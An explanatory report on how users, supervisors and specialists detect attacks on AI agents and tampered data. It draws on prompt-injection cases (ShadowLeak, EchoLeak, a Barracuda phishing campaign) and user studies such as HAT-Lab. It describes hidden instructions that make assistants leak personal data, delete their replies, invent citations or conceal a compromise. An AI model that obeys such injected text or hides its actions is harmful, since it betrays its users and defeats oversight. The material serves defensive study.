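# How people recognise and respond to security events in the AI systems they use and oversee

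## What is an AI security event, and what can an operator see of it?

An AI security event is an attack on an AI system, tampering with its data or tools, or an action by the system outside its authorised scope, whether or not anyone notices. The people who might notice are the system's operators, meaning anyone who uses, supervises or answers for it while it runs, from an office worker with an email assistant to an engineer on call overnight. Psychologists have long studied people in similar positions, who monitor automation in aviation, work among alarms in hospitals or see security warnings in web browsers. AI agents carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. They make it more pressing to understand how people notice and respond to problems, because an agent can do harm before its user reads any of the result.

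Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw that the security company found in 2025 in Deep Research, the ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes up what it found. In its example, an employee asks the assistant to go through the day's email and collect anything about the arrival of a new colleague. One message looks like routine correspondence about a restructuring, but its sender has added instructions in type too small or too pale for a person to see. They tell the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a web page. The assistant reads this message with the rest, sends the data and delivers its report.

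The employee could have seen almost nothing. The request came from the servers of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the screen showed no sign of it and the employer's network monitoring had no traffic to inspect. The email's instructions did require a "compliance status" in the finished report, which a careful reader might have questioned, but this was a weak clue.

Security researchers call this technique prompt injection: an attacker places instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email with the same wording and reports a 50% success rate in testing, while Radware claims 100% for its final version. Neither company says how many trials it ran, and Radware sells protection against such attacks. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025. In November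 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) said that attackers had not yet adopted the technique to any significant extent. That description now looks dated, as Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that the email-security company Barracuda had analysed a phishing campaign whose messages carried an ordinary lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

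### What the event corrupts, and what shows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *event* includes a broad definition, "any observable occurrence in a network or system", which would cover a routine log-in. The same entry has a narrower definition, under "cyber incident", which covers actions with an actual or potentially adverse effect. The sense used here is closer to the narrower one. An event can be observable to some people and not others. For example, a request may leave a line in a provider's server log, but the user whose data it carried will never read that log.

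It helps to sort events by the part of the system that has gone wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated work tasks, each with a compromised agent, and grouped them by what the user assumes: that the agent's information is authentic, that its memory is sound, or that its tools do what they should. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a longer list from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. It includes agents that exceed their scope because of leaked credentials, or because of their own misaligned behaviour without an outside attacker. The table below draws on both and adds tampering with the model itself.

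| Part affected | Example | What an operator may see |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Hidden text in a CV makes a hiring assistant favour one candidate | An odd ranking, a false urgent item in a summary, or nothing |
| Memory or stored data | An attacker plants documents in the store that a coding assistant consults, and it recommends a malicious software package | An unfamiliar package name |
| Tools | An altered tool description makes a travel agent inflate one vendor's price | A plausible comparison with one wrong figure |
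| Model | Someone tampers with the training data or the model file, or substitutes a weaker model | Slower or worse work, or nothing until a particular input triggers the change |
| Authorised scope | An agent uses credentials or deletes files that its task did not call for | An unexpected request for permission, an alert, missing files, or nothing |

"Nothing" appears repeatedly in the right-hand column, and the signs that do exist seldom look like a security problem. A user notices the wrong price in the travel task only by looking it up elsewhere. Slower or worse work from a tampered model looks like the effect of a busy server or a routine update. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that poisoned memory can change an agent's behaviour long after the interaction that planted the poison. A user who notices something odd therefore has little reason to connect it with a document from weeks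 before. In one of the email tasks that Li and colleagues built, the agent replies to an attacker with private information and then deletes the reply, removing a sign the user might have noticed.

Some signs of a security event mislead the operator. In one of Barracuda's examples, reported by Mascellino, a hidden block in an invoice email made the summarising assistant add a false priority action to change a supplier's payment details. The employee can see this item, but it looks like a task to complete.

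### Three operators and the steps they must complete

What a person can see also depends on their job. A user wants a task finished and sees mainly the output. A supervisor approves actions and sees approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse an action before an agent takes it. A responder handles alerts, which are signals from a monitoring tool that something may need attention now. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for these positions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, as the supervisor does, and a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, as the responder does. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, so they cannot catch individual actions as they happen.

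A person can switch from using an AI system to supervising it within a minute. In November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase, which makes the user a supervisor while the prompt is on the screen. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" requires the user to keep the tab open, and the agent stops if the user leaves it. By March 2026, OpenAI had also described a check, applied to Deep Research among other features, that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. The system then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. If such a check had caught the request in the opening example, the employee might have seen that a colleague's name and home address were about to be sent.

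Operators also see two kinds of message about trustworthiness. An integrity warning is a message that someone may have tampered with a system, its data or its connection. A trust indicator is a persistent sign of how far to trust something, such as a padlock, a label or a confidence score. For example, NIST's website has a notice at the top of the page that a lock symbol means the visitor has safely connected to a .gov site. The lock applies to the connection and doesn't guarantee that the page's text is free of instructions aimed at an AI assistant that reads it.

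For any sign to be useful, an operator must notice it, interpret it as a possible problem, attribute it to the right cause, decide what to do, and then act or escalate. Escalating means passing the warning to someone with the authority or knowledge to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides this sequence into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means knowing what the system is doing and what the risks are, while intervention requires the opportunity, capability and resources to stop or override the system. A person may be able to monitor a system without being able to intervene, or the reverse.

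EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook and Teams, shows how the sequence fails at attribution. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how a single email could make Copilot leak internal data when the user later asked it an ordinary question. The victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. Many people would notice this, but nearly all of them would assume it was a glitch and carry on. To distinguish noticing from attribution, Li and colleagues asked participants first whether anything had seemed unusual and then what they thought had happened. They counted a correct description of the attack separately from a sense that something was wrong. They also treat action as distinct from both, since people who rate a task as dangerous may carry it out no more carefully.

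People in different roles have difficulty at different steps. A user who reads the output after the data have gone can report the leak but cannot prevent it. The approval prompt alerts a supervisor to an action, but the supervisor may still misinterpret it, because a short description may not reveal that a stranger's email prompted it. A responder may be able to shut an agent down but not know what its user asked for. Monitoring on the loop, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts it, therefore needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. In the Radware case, the action was not even unusual, because Deep Research is designed to open web pages.

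### Telling attacks from harmless events

Suppose one supervisor stops nine attacks out of ten and another stops seven. The first may be better at recognising attacks, or may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which developed in work on radar and perception, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring AI systems in general as a signal detection task.

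Each judgment has one of four outcomes. A hit is a real event detected, a miss is a real event overlooked, a false alarm is a harmless event treated as real, and a correct rejection is a harmless event rightly left alone. Phishing research offers numbers to fill them in. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) used these four outcomes to analyse whether people clicked on links in emails. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 participants each sorted 146 emails into phishing and legitimate, with these results:

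| | The email is phishing | The email is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participant labels it phishing | Hit: 74.7% | False alarm: 11.2% |
| Participant labels it legitimate | Miss: 25.3% | Correct rejection: 88.8% |

The theory supposes that every email produces some amount of suspicion in the reader. Phishing produces more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

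d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero, higher proportions positive and lower ones negative. For the phishing data, z(0.747) is 0.665 and z(0.112) is −1.216, so d' is about 1.88. Someone who guessed at random would score zero. The result is approximate because it pools 30 people and assumes two curves of equal width.

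The second quantity is the criterion, the amount of suspicion at which a person stops treating something as legitimate. A common measure is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, which is about 0.28 here. The positive value means that participants leaned towards calling an email legitimate, which is consistent with their missing phishing more often than they wrongly flagged ordinary mail.

If d' stays at 1.88 and the same people become warier, they can raise their hit rate from 75% to 90%, but their false-alarm rate rises from 11% to 27%. At a 95% hit rate they reject 41% of legitimate mail, and at 99% they reject 67%. They catch far more attacks, but they are no better at telling attacks from legitimate mail. To reach 90% while keeping false alarms at 11%, they would need a d' of about 2.5, which takes better evidence or more skill. A supervisor who refuses every request has a perfect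 hit rate, but the agent does no work. The right criterion depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, and on how rare attacks are, because when attacks are rare, most refusals block harmless actions.

Readers can't tell from a hit rate alone which kind of improvement an experiment produced. Li and colleagues put an attack in each of their nine tasks and counted a participant as perceiving a risk if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything was unusual. Some people might have answered "unsure" about a sound agent too. The phishing study reports both hit and false-alarm rates, but its participants had been asked to sort email, while a busy office worker opening a summary has no such instruction.

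### How an attack differs from a fault

The d' of 1.88 also applies only to one set of emails. Attackers can lower it by making their emails look more like ordinary ones, as they did in the campaign that Mascellino describes. The sample message showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted score from the spam filter, so the trust indicator helped the attacker.

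Attackers can adapt in ways that ordinary faults do not. Unlike a software bug, whose timing has nothing to do with the operator's attention, an attacker can choose a moment when the operator is unlikely to be watching. In OpenAI's example of an agent that ends up sharing bank statements, a busy user has told the agent to deal with the overnight email. Attackers can also rehearse, as Radware's researchers did when they tried several versions that failed before one succeeded. They can hide their traces as well. According to Reddy and Gujral, the EchoLeak email contained an instruction that Copilot should not mention it, so the answer gave the user no lead back to the cause. Microsoft fixed that flaw in May 2025, a month before it was published, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it in practice.

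A long record of good work is better evidence about faults than about attacks. A thousand clean runs suggest that an assistant seldom fails on ordinary email, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will handle an email written to make it fail. Most broken images are ordinary faults, though, and an operator who treated each one as an intrusion would soon have no time for anything else.

People may miss or disregard even a visible sign, and older research describes the main ways this happens. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well and other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act without one, instead of weighing the evidence. (Li and colleagues use the term more loosely, for over-trusting and under-scrutinising a system's output, which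 includes complacency.) Alert fatigue is a decline in the response to alerts when they are many and mostly false or unimportant. In signal detection terms, a responder with alert fatigue may have set the criterion for responding so high that few alerts meet it, whereas changing the criterion would not help a complacent user, who has not looked at the evidence.

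## Do users notice when an attacker has compromised their AI agent?

Users usually don't notice when an attacker has compromised their AI agent. The main evidence is a February 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, who tested 303 people using nine work tasks with compromised agents, built on a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). People who had seen only a one-time disclaimer reported something unusual for 8.6% of the attacks and correctly described 2.7%. When an alert interrupted people's work, the figures were 25.0% and 17.2%.

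The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and few were novices. About 87% used AI systems such as ChatGPT frequently or every day, 89% had a degree and 39% worked in IT. Each session lasted about 40 minutes and began with a survey of attitudes and a tutorial that encouraged people to concentrate on their work as they normally would. They then did three of the nine tasks, because all nine would have taken more than two hours. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already dated at the time of the study. In tests beforehand, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant faced three working attacks.

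Each person saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | What the participant saw | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | One notice at the start, similar to a cookie banner | 8.6% |
| Reminder | An icon and a short warning beside every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| Alert | A dialog box, triggered by suspicious output, that stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

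Only 24% of the people given the disclaimer confirmed that they had noticed it. More surprisingly, participants given the alert reported nothing unusual for three-quarters of the attacks, even though it had interrupted their work because the output looked suspicious.

### One task from the user's side

In the cover-letter task, a participant asks an agent to write professional letters for advertised jobs. The job description looks normal but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to spell "University" as "Universität". The agent returns fluent text that fits the job, with one German word in it.

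All the evidence the participant needs is now on the screen, but they have to read closely to find it. One student told the researchers, "I only checked the first few things if they matched", and trusted the agent after that. Checking the first few items is a sensible way to find a fault that affects everything, but it can easily miss one altered word in one of several letters. A participant who does see the word can also mistake it for a slip by the model or a detail from the applicant's CV.

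Afterwards, the participant answers questions about how many letters they read in detail, how much they trusted the letters and whether they noticed anything unusual. An answer of "unsure" still counts as perceiving a risk. A participant who writes only that a word was misspelled has noticed the symptom but not identified the attack. To identify it, they would have to work out that the agent received an instruction from a web page.

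Other tasks leave different kinds of clues. In one, an assistant books a medical appointment and then a flight, and enters "recent heart surgery" among the flight's special requirements. The agent has carried private information from one job into another without any attacker being involved. In another, hidden text in a depression questionnaire makes the agent report a dangerously high score for a patient who is not severely depressed. The user sees a plausible number and would have to check the patient's answers to find the error.

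### Why the alert helped more on some tasks

The alert made a large difference in the cover-letter task, where 40% of participants noticed the attack with the alert, compared with 6.3% with the disclaimer. In a web-search task, the figures were 50% and 9.8%. A malicious page in that task made the agent switch off its own search tool and invent the citations in its answer, which participants could discover by looking up a source. The alert helped much less in the travel task (15% compared with 7.9%) and the email task (15% compared with 9.3%).

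Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort that checking takes. Someone who rereads the cover letter after an alert can find the foreign word in it. The travel agent's comparison, however, looks complete, and the participant has to look up fares elsewhere to discover that one firm's is listed $10 too high. In the email task, checking may have been impossible as well as laborious, since the agent had deleted the incriminating reply. An alert can make people more suspicious, but it doesn't give them a better way to tell a sound answer from a corrupted one.

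Each of these rates represents only about 20 people, because the results tables list 60 people in the alert group, split across three sets of tasks. A rate of 40% is therefore about eight people, and 15% is about three. However, the cover-letter and travel tasks belonged to the same set, as did the search and email tasks, so the gap can't be due to more careful people doing the easier tasks. If each set had 20 people, participants noticed about 18 of 40 attacks in the two easy tasks and 6 of 40 in the two hard ones. That difference is unlikely to be chance, although Li and colleagues chose these four examples from nine.

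Some people who missed the attacks said they now trusted AI systems more, and the increase was greater among those who had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that such users took the warning as evidence that the system was well protected. This is a reasonable inference for someone who stops when asked, looks for a problem and finds none. But without a practical way to check, they can't tell a false alarm from a real attack they have missed.

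This effect may partly reflect who remained in the comparison. If an alert helps the more sceptical participants notice an attack, those who still miss it will tend to be more trusting. The claim that people welcomed the interruption needs similar caution. Participants who missed every attack even with the alert rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 among those in the alert group who noticed one.

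### What the percentages count

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but the figure fits tasks rather than people. The results tables list 183 people in the disclaimer group, who did three tasks each, and 47 of those 549 tasks is 8.6%. No whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. The chance that someone will notice a particular attack is therefore low, but elsewhere the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one in the course of three tasks.

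The group sizes are a more serious problem. The method section says random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results tables give 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the second, counted by task, reproduces all three published rates. If 82 people moved into the disclaimer group after random assignment, the groups may differ in more than the warnings they saw. Taking the tables at face value, the gap between the disclaimer and the alert is far too large to be due to chance, even if each person's three answers count as a single observation. However, the gap between the reminder and the alert could be due to chance. People noticed 36 of 180 attacks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert, and chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. HAT-Lab therefore gives only weak support to the idea that warnings that interrupt people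 work better than a persistent reminder.

Counting "unsure" answers as noticing an attack also raises the rates. When Li and colleagues compare participants by age, education and experience, their percentages work out to 75 attacks noticed in 909 tasks, but their rates for the three warnings work out to 128. The comparisons may have left out the "unsure" answers, which would explain the lower total. If so, about four in ten of the attacks counted as noticed in the headline rates were "unsure" answers.

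The questionnaire may have raised the rates further. In the published version for the cover-letter task, participants say whether they noticed anything unusual, then read that invisible content on the web page had manipulated one letter, and then rate how severe such a problem would be. Li and colleagues report severity ratings for all nine tasks, so participants presumably read a similar description each time. Reading one would have given them good reason to be suspicious when answering questions about the next task.

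This order of questions also weakens the evidence for the paper's "awareness-action gap". Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of its occurrences. If they gave the rating after reading about the attack, the rating doesn't show that they recognised the danger while working and carried on anyway.

The researchers asked about awareness only after the work, which could also have lowered the rates, because participants might have forgotten a brief doubt or decided that it wasn't worth mentioning. The disclaimer group did receive a warning, so 8.6% is not the rate for people who had none. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment on conversations with a manipulative AI agent, does compare people who see warning flags on the agent's messages with people who see none.

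### Whether people noticed attacks or grew warier

Every task in HAT-Lab included an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate. Without one, nobody can calculate d', which measures how well people tell attacks from harmless events. If, hypothetically, people given the disclaimer had reported something unusual in 3% of attack-free tasks, and people given the alert in 12%, d' would be about 0.5 in both groups. The alert would then have made people more willing to report a problem but no better at recognising one.

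Participants' written descriptions are better evidence, because a person can't explain an attack correctly just by being warier. By the same calculation as before, people given the disclaimer correctly described about 15 of the 47 attacks they noticed, while people given the alert correctly described about 31 of 45. This suggests that people given the alert understood the attacks better, although the alerts or the earlier questionnaires may have given them some of the explanation.

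People's answers also don't always match what they do. A participant might answer "no" and still correct the German word before sending the letter, or answer "unsure" and send it anyway. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measures behaviour directly in a task called Hidden Agenda. Participants work with a tutor that seems helpful but has secret instructions, such as to get them to click a suspicious link or run unreadable code in their browser.

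### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which technical expertise makes people more vulnerable. With the disclaimer, participants with advanced IT or coding experience noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for other users. Their explanation is that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but take for granted the process that produced it.

The difference is too small to support this. In counts, it is 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342. The gap is 2.9 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance, is about 2.5 points:

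z = 2.9 / 2.5 ≈ 1.2

If the two groups were equally good at noticing attacks, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 24% of the time, above the conventional 5% threshold. Experts also scored lower with the reminder (18.4% against 21.5%) and the alert (22.2% against 26.5%), but combining all three comparisons only lowers the figure to about 17%. This calculation treats each person's three tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

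The comparison is also weak because the experts and the other users didn't face the same mix of attacks. The researchers grouped the medical task and the two coding tasks into one set and assigned it to people with relevant backgrounds. Within the coding tasks, the largest difference was for the malicious software package, which 8.1% of other users noticed and no experts did. The percentages for the two coding tasks would fit groups of 22 experts and 37 other users, in which case only three people noticed the package. HAT-Lab gives no sign that technical expertise protects people, but it doesn't establish that expertise makes them more vulnerable.

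The statistical evidence is stronger for formal education. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while those with less education noticed 10.7%. Li and colleagues calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, but they tested ten factors, and the calculation again seems to treat tasks as independent. People who had heard of or experienced problems with AI noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who had not.

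The largest differences are harder to interpret. Participants who said they had little trust in an agent's output noticed 23.2% of attacks, while those with more trust noticed 7.0%. Li and colleagues regard this as evidence for a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. But participants rated their trust after seeing the output, and someone who has spotted a wrong fare will naturally trust the agent less. The results for trust measured before the tasks are mixed. The 85 people who noticed at least one attack started with slightly lower trust than the rest, but initial trust made no difference in the comparison by task.

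Li and colleagues also propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people learn by experiencing simulated attacks. In the reminder and alert groups, over 90% of participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. These were stated intentions from people who had already noticed one attack. The experiment had no later session to test whether they would catch the next one, or would just become suspicious of the agent's work even when it was sound.

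### Fine print that people and agents both miss

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave people and agents the same web tasks and compared their mistakes, whereas HAT-Lab's participants judged work that an agent had done for them. The researchers took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including those of airlines, health services and government offices, and made six malicious versions of each task, for a total of 234 web pages. Six agents attempted all 234. Each of 39 people did six tasks, one for each type of attack. They used a fictional identity and were told to protect its details as they would their own.

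The study is named after fine-print injection, an attack in which a long privacy policy appears before the task is complete. The policy has a harmful instruction in the middle and wording that makes the request for personal data look legitimate. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 (89.7%) went on to enter sensitive information that the task didn't need.

The table gives the share of attempts in which each attack succeeded. The range for agents runs from the most resistant to the least.

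| Attack | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction in a privacy policy | 89.7% | 17.9% to 74.4% |
| Form field asking for irrelevant private data | 74.4% | 7.7% to 76.9% |
| Phishing link | 38.5% | 0% to 38.5% |
| Paid subscription switched on by default | 76.9% or 35.9% | 74.4% to 100% |
| Emotional appeal to switch on a subscription | 69.2% | 0% to 2.6% |
| Link that freezes the page | 10.3% | 0% to 17.9% |

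Chen and colleagues give two different figures for how often people missed a subscription box that was ticked by default, 76.9% in their results table and 35.9% in their text. If the lower figure is right, people are much better than agents at spotting a box that someone else has ticked, as the researchers argue. If the higher figure is right, people are only a little better than most of the agents.

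People and agents both failed on the privacy policy, but for different reasons. People skim or skip legal text, so they never saw the instruction. The agents processed the whole policy and were liable to obey the instruction. The emotional appeal had the opposite result to the default subscription. People often gave in to it, while agents ignored an offer that had nothing to do with their task. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, though people's habits with privacy policies have probably changed less.

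Two features of the study's design may make people seem worse at noticing attacks than they are. Participants were given a profile containing the credit score and insurance number that the malicious pages requested, so they may have thought they were meant to use them. The study also had no clean version of the privacy policy for comparison. Most people accept harmless policies without reading them too, so the 97.4% acceptance rate reflects reading habits more than the ability to recognise a malicious policy when reading it.

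Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, but their participants did the tasks themselves and never saw an agent's work. Fine-print attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against the agent built on Anthropic's Claude. If a supervisor overlooked them as often as these participants did, and independently of the agent, about 67% would still succeed. Under the same assumptions, the success rate of the default-subscription attack on the GPT-4o agent would fall from 97.4% to 75% using the higher human figure, or to 35% using the lower one. Adding a supervisor helps most where people and agents miss different attacks, and both often miss hidden legal text.

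### When people watch the agent work

Several of the same researchers then tested supervision directly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 dark patterns, web designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants did some tasks alone and supervised an agent on others. When supervising, they saw the agent's written plan on one side of a split screen and its live actions on the other, and they could take over at any time.

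People avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. Avoidance rose for ten of the 16 manipulative patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. For harmful default settings it rose from 33.3% to 80.0%, although the percentages suggest that each figure comes from about a dozen people or fewer. Yet people were slightly less aware of the manipulation when supervising. When asked, they said they had not noticed any 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they had worked alone.

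Tang and colleagues explain this with an observation from the sessions, where supervisors often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping kept them away from the manipulative design whether or not they had seen it. In HAT-Lab's terms, such a person might have perceived nothing and still come to no harm. However, the task remains undone, and a cautious supervisor will also stop agents that are working properly.

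Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product the agent had selected, or the single tab it had opened. One, whose agent had clicked on an item, said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, but otherwise they tended to accept what it did.

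Users who stop an agent only when something surprises them will miss attacks that show them nothing unusual. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 prompt-injection scenarios, in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent followed the injected instruction and hid the compromise in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the injected instruction makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal-looking list and has no reason to stop the agent.

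More effort doesn't necessarily help users notice a compromise. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose code could contain silent defects, which are errors that produce no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. These defects were not attacks, but someone looking for an attack also has to know which check would reveal it. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied considerably. Confidence was no better a guide in HAT-Lab, where people who began highly confident that they could spot problems in AI output noticed 8.0% of the attacks and less confident people noticed 8.9%.

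## Do specialists notice tampered images, sensor data or code suggestions?

Specialists often miss tampering in their own field, but they do better when they can compare the suspect material with something the attacker hasn't touched. HAT-Lab found no evidence that IT experience helped people notice a compromised agent, but only three of its nine tasks required professional knowledge. Studies of radiologists, pilots and programmers are a stricter test of expertise, because their participants judge scans, instruments or code for a living or are training to do so.

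### Radiologists reading altered scans

For *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) hired three radiologists to read 80 CT scans of lungs, without telling them that some had been altered. The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience and spent about ten minutes on each scan. Twenty scans were authentic. The researchers had used software to add signs of cancer to 30 and remove them from the other 30, by replacing a small block of tissue with a generated one that fitted the surrounding anatomy. The software was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

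The three radiologists correctly judged whether the patient had cancer in 59 of 60 readings of authentic scans. On the altered scans, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings where the software had added it, and found none in 81 of the 90 where the software had removed it. They thought about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers asked whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near a single removed tumour, and the other two mentioned nothing.

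The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to find the tampering in 20 more scans. Knowing about the attack helped with added cancers, which now misled them 70% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction. It hardly helped with removed cancers, which misled them 90% of the time (results section) or 87% (introduction).

The detailed results for removals are worse than those percentages suggest. Together, the radiologists correctly flagged 2 of 30 places where a tumour had been removed, and wrongly flagged 5 of 23 places where there had never been one. The samples are small, but they provide no evidence that the radiologists could tell these places apart.

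A suspicious reader can examine an added tumour for flaws, and one radiologist found a pattern that gave several of them away. When a tumour has been removed, the reader doesn't know where to look, because the altered area resembles the healthy tissue in the rest of the lung. The warning also helps only if the forgery has flaws that a person can see. In a separate test, the same radiologist read 20 scans, ten of which contained real tumours that the researchers had crudely pasted in. The radiologist identified all ten fakes, helped by mismatched noise and airways that stopped abruptly, but also called three of the ten authentic scans fake.

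### How suspicion affects the reading of real images

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) measured false alarms more thoroughly. The researchers used a GAN to insert or remove cancerous tissue in mammograms so that a diagnostic AI model would give the wrong answer. The model then misclassified 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists labelled each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They didn't have to make a diagnosis.

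In the lesson that followed, each radiologist studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, with a third image showing the difference. Nobody explained what to look for. The radiologists then judged 440 new images, again half of them altered. In the table, the false-alarm columns count every real image that a radiologist didn't accept as real, including the few marked "unsure".

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images caught, before lesson | After lesson | False alarms, before lesson | After lesson |
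|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | under 1% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

The radiologist with 13 years of experience seems to have learned a good deal if one looks only at the altered images. But her false alarms rose just as much as her hits. Her d' barely moved:

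before: d' = z(0.51) − z(0.35) ≈ 0.41

after: d' = z(0.65) − z(0.51) ≈ 0.36

After the lesson, one radiologist was more willing to call any image fake. The radiologist with seven years of experience was far better at the task, and her d', a measure of how well she told altered images from real ones, was about 2.1 both before and after the lesson. The newest radiologist got worse. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience caught many more altered images with few extra false alarms. She had made so few false alarms at the start that we can't tell from the figures whether she became more skilled or slightly more willing to suspect an image.

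Zhou and colleagues are more optimistic about these results. They argue that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms, because the extra checks are a small burden and a missed attack could do serious harm. Whether hospitals could tolerate them depends on how rare attacks are. If one mammogram in a thousand were altered, the best of the five radiologists would raise about 60 false alarms per thousand images and catch the altered one 71% of the time. A hospital would then investigate about 85 images for each real attack it found. In the experiment, half the images were altered and the radiologists had nothing else to look for.

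The participants also saw the images without the patient's history or earlier scans, which a clinic would normally have. Zhou and colleagues note that these records would quickly expose an image of the wrong patient. The records are less useful against a small, targeted change. An earlier mammogram could reveal that a tumour had been removed if it was already visible then. It can't show that an added tumour is false, because screening is meant to find tumours that have appeared since. A biopsy could show whether the tumour is real, as could a fresh scan on equipment the attacker can't reach.

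Both sets of forgeries are old. Zhou and colleagues expected later generators to produce higher-resolution fakes that people would find harder to recognise, and image generation has advanced a long way since 2021. Radiologists today would therefore probably catch a smaller share of fakes than these detection rates suggest.

### Drone operators with a camera to compare

A drone's position is easier to check, because its camera doesn't depend on its satellite receiver. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. The operator's map shows the drone at that false position, while the camera shows what is actually below it. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) proposed that operators could detect spoofing by comparing the map with the camera view.

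In the experiment, 36 people supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and the other with six. They had to visit targets, avoid hazards and count road intersections in the video. They occasionally received a notice that a particular drone might be under attack, and nearly half of these notices were false. They could then open the drone's camera view, compare it with the map and decide whether to take control of the drone and send it home.

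Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and wrongly accepted 16% of the false notices. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8, close to the figure for people sorting phishing emails from ordinary ones. The participants weren't professional drone pilots and had learned the system from a tutorial and one practice session. They did about as well with six drones as with three.

The way they made the comparison seems to have mattered less than making it at all. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) describe what appears to be the same experiment and count 641 location checks, about 83% of them correct:

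| What participants compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes of terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Distinctive landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

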